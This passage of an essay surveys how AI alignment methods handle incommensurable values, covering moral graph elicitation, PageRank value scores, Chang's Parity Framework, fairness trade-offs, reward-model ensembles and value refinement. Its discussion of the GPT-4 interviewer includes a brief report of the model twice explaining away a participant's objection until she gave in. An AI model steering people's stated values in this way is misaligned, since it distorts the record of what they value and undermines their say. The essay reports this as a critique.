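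*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that language models programmed with a deontological outlook, which emphasises duties, or a utilitarian one, which emphasises consequences, can shift people's own moral inclinations. It also asked participants how they would vote on 11 imaginary policies, to look for effects beyond the conversation. GPT-4, by contrast, was instructed to find out what the moral graph's participants already valued. The experiment gives some reason to worry because it shows that such influence is possible, but it does not show that GPT-4 distorted the moral graph.

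Edelman and colleagues make a similar objection to values-as-text. After a long conversation with an AI system, they say, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they simply accepted. The interview they prefer has the same problem. Letting people correct their cards helps, but the woman who objected to "Religious Adherence" gave in after GPT-4 twice explained why her objection didn't matter.

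### Does wisdom become a common scale?

The graph itself can leave two values unranked. But to find the winning values for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm that gives every item in a network a score. It was designed for web pages, which score highly if other high-scoring pages link to them. In a moral graph, the score of a value v is

s(v) = t + 0.85 × (the sum of s(u)/n(u) over every value u with an arrow to v).

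Here t is the same for every value, n(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and 0.85 is the usual setting. Suppose discipline, curiosity and family environment all applied in the same context, with a single arrow from discipline to curiosity. Discipline and family environment would each score t, and curiosity would score t + 0.85t = 1.85t. Participants thought neither curiosity nor family environment was wiser than the other, but curiosity would score almost twice as high only because they thought it was wiser than discipline.

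"Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion, appearing in 22% of their 60 interviews. As more people took part, it rose to the top when values were ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly when they were ranked by number of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that PageRank finds expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance, though the result covers only one value in one of the three scenarios.

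We could keep the graph's arrows and drop the scores, so that a system would prefer one value to another only if people had judged it wiser, and would leave other pairs unranked. However, one training method the paper suggests would turn positions in the graph into comparisons for a reward model, which would put every answer on a single scale again.

The graph also describes a group, and each participant judged only three stories, so it doesn't show how any one person would trade off all the values that matter to her. It also doesn't show how often values are incommensurable. Klingefjord and colleagues say they had to leave a conflict unresolved only about 4% of the time. That could mean that most conflicts have a wise solution, or that GPT-4 is good at making a change of values sound wise.

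### What has happened since

Klingefjord later raised money to train a model on these ideas. In the grant proposal, *Wise AI*, he warned that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods. The team's organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, has since released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on artificially generated conversations about values. Its training included direct preference optimization, so the model still learned partly from comparisons.

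In *Model Integrity and Character* (2026), Klingefjord suggests that a model with a strong and stable character would be harder to manipulate and less likely to misread vague instructions. He adds that this still needs empirical work.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues regard moral graph elicitation as an early example of a broader programme, which they call thick models of value. They want such models to meet three requirements:

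- *Robustness.* The model should distinguish values and norms from tastes, fads and addictions, and tell a considered change of mind from manipulation.
- *Collective values.* It should represent shared norms and social roles as well as what each individual wants.
- *Generalisation.* It should guide decisions in situations that nobody had in mind when they stated their values.

They compare a thick model to a grammar, which restricts how you can form a sentence but doesn't determine what you say. They describe four ways to restrict what counts as a value or norm. The table adds a difficult case for each.

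| Restriction | Example | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| It has the right subject or format | Moral graph elicitation accepts only non-instrumental criteria | A religious prohibition of abortion |
| It comes from a real practice | A community accepts the norm, or somebody formed the value by facing a moral problem | A caste system that most of a community accepts |
| It has some basic kind of fitness | Honesty is useful to many people in many situations | A hermit's love of solitude |
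| It improves on another value or norm | Respect for a listener can show when tact should come before honesty | A recruit to a cult who thinks each step has made him wiser |

As Edelman and colleagues say, these restrictions don't impose any single vision of a good life, but they aren't neutral, and they can conflict. A caste system may pass the second test but fail the third, if fitness means that we could justify a norm to everyone who has to live under it. The designers of a thick model have to decide which tests to use and what to do when the tests conflict. Edelman and colleagues criticise advocates of laundered preferences for relying on outside judgments of this kind. Their own approach also relies on such judgments, but it makes them part of the model, where other people can see and dispute them.

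The fourth restriction is the most relevant to incommensurability. If two values conflict, we can look for a more comprehensive value that explains when each should come first. The job-seeker might realise that she really wants work she could happily do for twenty years, and she might then be able to work out how much security she needs. That would give her a reason for her ranking instead of an arbitrary weight. But she might not find such a value, and a pluralist like Isaiah Berlin would expect this to happen quite often.

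In a table comparing the three approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The same table compares people trapped in endless scrolling on social media with an imagined assistant that realises its user wants vitality and joy, not just a longer life. This comparison is unfair because most ideas look better before anyone has built them. The paper's list of open questions is more cautious, and includes whether moral graph elicitation would work for larger and more diverse populations and whether the values it collects can guide an AI agent in ways users would endorse.

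### Do reasons predict choices better than preferences do?

If a record of someone's reasons captures more of what she values, it should help us predict what she will choose in new situations. The trial of moral graph elicitation measured whether participants said they felt represented, but didn't test whether their reasons helped predict their choices.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a more suitable test. Participants played a role-playing game about privacy. A version of GPT, instructed to interpret people as an anthropologist would, inferred their values. A few days later, the participants answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer outside a café to get a 50% discount. The researchers compared the model's predictions with these answers and with the predictions of versions of GPT without the anthropological instructions. To find out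 whether reasons help, they would also need to test a model that had seen only the same people's past choices.

Nora and Felix, who ranked four ways of responding to a colleague's mistake in the same order, show why the result could go either way. If Nora's card includes attending to whether a colleague feels abandoned, we can use it to predict that she will refuse to send the manager proof of the colleague's guilt. We couldn't predict that from her ranking. But Felix is unlikely to say in an interview that he pays attention to who gets blamed, and even if he did, the interviewer should set it aside as merely instrumental. His card might include caring about good work instead, and we would wrongly predict that he too would refuse to send the proof.

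The interview's designers meant it to remove motives like Felix's, because they want AI systems to follow the values people endorse. That may be the right aim for a system that gives advice, but an accurate record of someone's values could then predict her behaviour worse than her past choices do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' three-stage model, by contrast, is meant to describe how people actually decide, so it would have to include Felix's fear of blame among the things he evaluates.

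## What should an AI system do when neither option is better?

An AI system acting for a person may find nothing in her values and reasons that ranks two options, however well it knows them, but it still has to do something.

Suppose the job-seeker lets a system accept one of her offers. Its designers gave security a weight of 55%, so job A scores 5.75, job B scores 5.35, and the system accepts A. She had no preference between the jobs, so the system hasn't gone against one. Now suppose 100,000 people with the same gap in their preferences use the system. If they had chosen for themselves, some would probably have taken A and others B, and some would have come to care more about security or creativity while deciding. The system instead puts them all in the safer, less creative job, though none of them had come to prefer it. Even if an employer had paid the designers to choose 55% instead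 of 45%, no user could point to a preference that the system had ignored.

Wang has a related worry about systems designed to respect several values. Suppose all ethics experts agree that efficiency and fairness both matter, and are certain that no exact rate of exchange between them is correct. The experts have no disagreement or uncertainty left to resolve, but a system that maximises a weighted sum of the two must still use an exact rate, so it will treat choices that every expert considers hard as if they were settled.

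Wang also thinks we might not trust such a system. If Sartre's student had chosen between his mother and the war without difficulty, we would think something was wrong with him. This worry seems weaker because, as Wang admits, people have long let ordinary computer programs make choices for them without expecting the programs to find anything hard. But AI systems now do more kinds of work with less supervision.

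### Pick, follow a rule, ask or commit

A system could pick at random. This is quick, takes little computation, and doesn't steer all users toward the same option. But a series of random picks can leave the system with an option worse than one it turned down earlier, so it needs a record of what it has turned down, as in Thornley's policy.

The system could instead follow a rule fixed in advance, such as "take the more secure job". A published rule treats similar people alike, and anyone can check whether the system followed it. But it steers everyone toward the same kind of job, and choosing the rule may be as hard as choosing between the jobs.

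Handing the choice back lets the job-seeker decide for herself. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues studied, a robot never loses by deferring to someone who can report that options are incomparable. But real people have limited time and attention, which may be why they wanted a system to choose for them.

Finally, the system could commit itself to one job by changing its own objectives until it preferred that job. Wang calls this resolving a hard choice, as distinct from identifying one, which means being able to tell it apart from a tie and from a choice with a clear answer. A system resolves a hard choice if it forms a preference by deliberating, without learning any new facts. If it picks at random or follows a fixed rule, it selects an option without resolving the choice.

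Wang argues that current AI agents can do neither. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only through procedures that people designed for their own purposes. This doesn't clearly show that the systems can't resolve a choice, since parents and schools also shape how children learn to revise their aims. Wang's better reasons for caution are that a system able to reorder its values might do so in ways we don't want, that its decisions would be harder to explain, and that we may want to keep some trade-offs for ourselves.

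Wang suggests that picking at random partly releases an agent from responsibility, because it breaks the connection between the agent's internal states and its choice. If we ever want to hold AI systems accountable for hard choices, they would have to resolve those choices rather than pick at random. Wang grants that most philosophers seem to doubt that we should hold AI systems accountable.

### Chang's Parity Framework

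In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) proposes that people make the commitment in a hard choice and that the system learn from it. She calls her design the Parity Framework, after parity, the relation she thinks holds between the options in such a choice.

Chang's framework starts from her objection to non-evaluative proxies. A hiring system would work with judgments such as "Arun is productive", not with the name of his university. People who know his work could supply the judgment, or another program could infer it from posts in which Arun boasts about his production targets and his colleagues complain that he never comes to karaoke. Chang thinks this is legitimate because the program that ranks the candidates receives only the judgment. But the first program still relies on proxies, and if it misreads the posts, its mistake carries over into the ranking. Still,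 Arun's manager can dispute the claim that he is productive more easily than she can dispute a pattern in thousands of CVs.

Chang also wants many small systems instead of one large one, each covering situations where the same values matter. The values that matter when hiring for a factory differ from those that matter when hiring for a philosophy department. She thinks experts could draw the boundaries fairly easily. That seems right for factories and universities, but the same values can matter to different degrees from one factory to another. A factory close to bankruptcy may need productivity far more than a prosperous one.

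Most decision-making systems can choose one option, choose the other, or report a tie. Chang adds a fourth output, "hard choice", which brings in a person. We can illustrate this with her four job candidates and invented scores.

| Candidate | Productivity | Teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Arun | 8 | 3 |
| Bing | 4 | 7 |
| Charlie | 7 | 5 |
| Delicia | 5 | 6.8 |

Suppose that any weight on productivity from 40% to 60% is acceptable. Arun beats Bing above 50%, and Charlie beats Delicia above about 47%, so both choices are hard. (Chang hasn't settled on this mathematics. The philosopher Kit Fine has been developing a version for her that assigns numbers to approximate differences in value, not to the options themselves.)

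When the system reports that Arun and Bing are on a par, the hiring committee can commit to productivity, which means backing it as something the firm stands for. The system then makes the smallest change that puts Arun ahead, by dropping every weight on productivity of 50% or less. When Charlie and Delicia apply later, Charlie wins at every remaining weight, so the system doesn't need to ask the committee again.

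The committee can also drift, by choosing Arun for his productivity without committing the firm to productivity. The system then records that Arun was chosen over Bing but doesn't change the weights, so the choice between Charlie and Delicia will still be hard.

Chang insists that the committee must actually make the commitment. Suppose the system could predict perfectly that the committee would commit to productivity, and adjusted its weights without asking. It would then rank Charlie above Delicia, although the choice was still hard by the committee's actual values. Chang's conclusion follows if commitments create reasons, as she believes. Someone who thinks a commitment only reveals what the committee already cared about will see less wrong with relying on a good prediction.

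The order of the applications also matters. If Charlie and Delicia had applied first, and the committee had committed to teamwork and hired Delicia, the system would have kept only the weights below about 47% and would later have ranked Bing above Arun. Chang accepts this dependence on order because she thinks people's values develop through their commitments. But the committee may have meant to favour teamwork only in Delicia's case, so the system should at least ask how far a commitment extends.

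The framework also changes what counts as an error. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments such as prison sentences and foster placements. Chang replies that some of this variation may be harmless, because two foster homes can be on a par for the same child. This is a good point about a single child, but two defendants with the same record could reasonably object to receiving different sentences, even if each sentence was acceptable by itself. A fixed rule deals with that complaint better than a series of commitments.

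Chang admits that her design would be too slow for some uses and could never be fully autonomous. She thinks these limits are appropriate, because the more hard choices a field contains, the less suitable it is for AI.

### Is there a hard limit on AI?

Goodman had drawn a stricter conclusion from Chang's theory. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, which turns everything good or bad about a result into one number. Goodman argues that options on a par can't have such numbers, so AI can't resolve hard choices, however intelligent it is, and it would be wrong to let it try. Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn our values by watching what we choose wouldn't help, because some of our reasons come from commitments we haven't made yet.

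Goodman's main example is the choice of a definition of fairness for a hiring algorithm. Suppose an algorithm assesses 100 men and 100 women.

| | Recommended | Good candidates among them | Not recommended | Good candidates among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Women | 20 | 16 | 80 | 16 |

For both sexes, 80% of the people the algorithm recommends are good candidates, as are 20% of those it rejects. In this sense the algorithm is calibrated. But it recommends 40 of the 50 good men (80%) and only 16 of the 32 good women (50%), so it violates another definition of fairness, equal opportunity, which requires good candidates of both sexes to have the same chance of being recommended. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration and two other fairness conditions cannot in general all be met, even approximately.

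The proof shows that we can't have every kind of fairness at once, but not that the kinds are on a par. We might have good reasons to put equal opportunity first in hiring and calibration first in medical tests. Even if they are on a par, Goodman agrees that people can commit to one definition and build it into a system. So his limit concerns who chooses the objective, and a machine can still pursue it afterwards. A machine with a one-way utility can also choose acceptably.

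Wang agrees with Chang and Goodman that AI design neglects hard choices, but has four complaints about their arguments:

- They don't distinguish between kinds of AI. A language model can tell you that Lisbon or Barcelona is a hard choice and explain why, which a route planner can't. (Goodman was writing before ChatGPT.)
- They don't explain why a machine has to recognise hard choices, when older programs never did.
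- They define hard choices by the reasons an agent has, but AI systems don't respond to reasons. A self-driving car may always prefer arriving late to a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian. Wang would say that it ranks the options correctly without having a reason.
- They propose nothing constructive.

The last complaint doesn't fit Chang's draft, which describes prototypes that engineers are building. The third also matters less for her framework than for her theory, because in the framework only the committee has to respond to reasons. The machine has to flag the cases the committee would find hard, and it might do this without finding anything hard itself.

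### Disagreement inside the machine

We might identify cases where neither option is better by asking a language model, as people already do. Wang objects that such a model only describes how people would see the choice and doesn't weigh any objectives of its own. But an accurate description may be enough for a system that gives advice.

There is some reason to doubt its accuracy. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested models on problems about preferences, some with incomplete information and some with no solution. The models systematically failed to distinguish problems with a determinate answer from those without one, even when they only had to check an answer. The problems without solutions came from social choice theory, which studies how to combine several people's preferences, so this isn't direct evidence about gaps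 in one person's preferences.

An even split in a system's probabilities doesn't tell us that a choice is hard. A system might give Lisbon and Barcelona a 50% chance each because they are incommensurable, because they are equally good, or because it knows too little about them.

Wang suggests using an ensemble of reward models, each weighting the objectives slightly differently. If all the models score the same option higher, the system prefers that option. If they all score the options equally, it is indifferent. If they disagree, it reports a hard choice. This applies the idea behind the multi-utility representation, so an ensemble built from the weights the job-seeker accepts would report a hard choice between A and B.

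The models might also disagree because information is missing. Engineers often train several models on slightly different data and treat disagreement as a sign that the data don't settle the answer. Suppose the job-seeker gives security a weight of exactly 50%, but nobody knows whether job A's employer is close to bankruptcy. If it is, A scores 6 for security and 4.5 overall. If it isn't, A scores 10 for security and 6.5 overall. Job B scores 5.5. A model that assumes the employer is close to bankruptcy will choose B, and a model that assumes it isn't will choose A. This isn't a hard choice in the strict sense, because the missing fact would show which job is better, so somebody should check the employer's accounts.

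We could separate these cases with a two-layer ensemble. Each acceptable weight would have several models with different estimates of the facts. If models with the same weight disagree, the system needs more information. If they agree with one another but disagree with models that have other weights, the choice is hard. This extends Wang's proposal, itself an untested concept, and would make the system even slower and more expensive to run.

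It also wouldn't satisfy an epistemicist, who thinks that one weight is correct and that the range reflects our ignorance of which one. Wang says that the ensemble, unlike methods for optimising under uncertainty, is based on the assumption that no single correct weight exists. This difference is in what designers believe about the models and wouldn't appear in the models' output. The system could often respond in the same way on either view. If looking up more facts won't help, it can ask the person to think about what matters to her, whether she would then be discovering a weight or settling on one.

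### Look for a better version of an option

Finding out more about what people want may remove a hard choice before anyone commits. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. Their only options seem to be dividing it or fighting over it. Then they learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that gives both what they want.

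London and Mohseni call this value refinement. The agent splits an option into more specific versions and evaluates each of them. They assume that the value she now gives an option A is the value she expects it to have after she has thought about it more carefully. If she splits A into two versions worth u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability of the first version given A, then

U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

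If she refines her best option, she can choose the better version instead of accepting the average. So if she thinks the versions might differ in value, she should expect to gain by refining, unless it takes too much effort. If each refinement takes the same effort but brings a smaller gain than the last, she should stop when she expects the next gain to be too small to justify the effort.

Refinement can also help when nobody knows how to weigh two values, or when it would be wrong to weigh them. Suppose job A's creativity score of 3 is an average. There is a one in five chance that she would spend part of each week on her own designs, which would make the score 7, and otherwise it would be 2. If she asks the employer and it agrees to the designs, job A would score 8 for security and 7 for creativity. Job B scores 4 for security and 7 for creativity, so job A would be more secure and equally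 creative, and she should take it whatever the weights are.

London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some positive probability of revealing an option that does at least as well on every value and better on one. The proof assumes that the agent already gives some weight to a range of outcomes in which there is such an option. The theorem therefore tells us little about how often this happens, and they say that it isn't guaranteed. Sartre's student could have asked about leave or about a post nearer home, but he couldn't have joined the Free French in England and also stayed with his mother.

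Searching for other versions of a job seems a good first step for a system that gives advice, because the search takes little computation and the job-seeker gives up nothing by looking. The system just has to check that the better version is available.

### Livers and cars

Somebody has to decide how far a donor's liver may travel. If it can go anywhere in the country, it can reach the sickest patient, but a long journey costs money and may damage the liver. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of versions of seven allocation schemes. One version ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance.

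Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and lives 500 miles away, while another has an urgency of 30 and lives 50 miles away. With a penalty of 1 point per 100 miles, they score 30 and 29.5, so the distant patient gets the liver. Raising the penalty to 1.2 points changes the scores to 29 and 29.4, and the nearer patient gets it instead.

The hard choice is which penalty to set, and Bertsimas and colleagues left it to policymakers. Once the penalty is set, the program has no hard choices to make. They recorded how each version affected deaths, regional differences in access, distances, and how sick the recipients were, and ruled out any version that did worse than another on some measure and better on none. A policy body can compare the remaining versions in public, when no liver is waiting to be allocated and nobody knows which patients will benefit. This combines a fixed rule with a human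 commitment, and it seems better than calling a committee for every close case, which a literal reading of Chang's framework might require.

A self-driving car has far less time. Its planning program repeatedly scores possible paths on safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use, adds up the weighted scores, and picks the path with the best total. According to Wang, engineers set the weights by testing them in various scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are morally correct. The car can't ask its passenger how much extra risk to a cyclist is acceptable for arriving a minute earlier. Wang points out that the car would be dangerous as well as useless if it handed every hard choice to a person.

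Picking at random doesn't suit the car very well either. If it tossed a coin at every step to decide whether to overtake a cyclist or stay behind, it might swerve back and forth. It would need to pick once and keep to its choice unless something changed.

That leaves the car with a rule fixed in advance. Here too, a public body could set part of the rule, such as how much space to give cyclists. But driving involves many more kinds of situation than liver allocation does, so the rule will rank options its writers hadn't considered. A small bias in the weights may also put the same people at slightly higher risk on millions of journeys. Nobody could correct this during a journey, but regulators could later check where the risks had fallen and change the weights.

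### Does incommensurability limit automation?

*Apples, Oranges, and AGI* summarises McCay's 2025 *AI & Society* article "Apples and oranges". McCay argues that incommensurable values could slow down the automation of work such as law, where people have to weigh justice against efficiency or rights against risk, but wouldn't stop it entirely. He describes a system that is brilliant at other tasks but can't respond rationally to such conflicts as only "super-ish".

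Incommensurability alone seems a weak obstacle to a machine doing a judge's job. A judge can't rank incommensurable options either, so that inability alone doesn't make the machine worse than her. It would be worse if it treated hard cases as easy, or if nobody could hold it responsible for its decisions. People may also insist on a human judge because she has the authority to decide, which would limit what we allow machines to do but not their abilities.

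When neither option is better, we may usually take either, so incommensurability can matter without paralysing us. A commenter on McCay's summary doubts that it matters at all, arguing that if it did, we would be paralysed, because almost everything we do might trade one incommensurable value for another. The commenter also argues that if there is any chance that two options are comparable, we should act on that possibility, because incommensurability gives us no reason to choose either one. But this helps only if we have some idea which option would be better if they were comparable.

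*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) argues more broadly that values are plural and conflict with one another, so they don't form a neat system that AI could model completely, and people will still have to deliberate for themselves. How much this limits AI in practice depends on how well AI systems handle new conflicts between values.

McCay's follow-up post, *an incommensurability benchmark*, accepts that models may get better at this and asks how we could measure it. We could check whether a model's answers are consistent, since we can't mark its choice as right or wrong when neither option is better. For example, the model should say that the job-seeker prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. If we hide the salaries, it should ask about them instead of calling the choice hard.

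### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with the norms suited to their roles, as we expect of a doctor or a teacher, instead of with preferences. Wang thinks incommensurability blocks this proposal too, because the norms of a role can also conflict, with no fixed rate for trading one off against another. For example, a medical assistant should protect its patient's health and respect her wishes, and sometimes it can't fully do both.

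Defenders of such norms can reasonably reply that a role can guide whoever fills it without ranking every option. It can include norms about what to do when other norms conflict. If two treatments are on a par, a good doctor explains how they differ and lets the patient choose. She doesn't need to know how many months of life an easier treatment is worth. Norms of this kind also explain why different AI systems should respond differently to hard choices. An adviser should return the choice to the person it advises, an allocation program should apply a public rule, and a self-driving car should keep to a safe plan.

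Wang could answer that these procedural norms can also conflict. For example, when a patient is unconscious and can't choose, her doctor may have to decide between waiting for her family and starting treatment. Whoever writes the norms has to settle such cases, and Wang worries that this would fall to experts, making it less democratic than learning from everyone's preferences. The concern is fair, but it also applies to learning from preferences, because an engineer who fits a single score to people's choices settles their hard choices for them.
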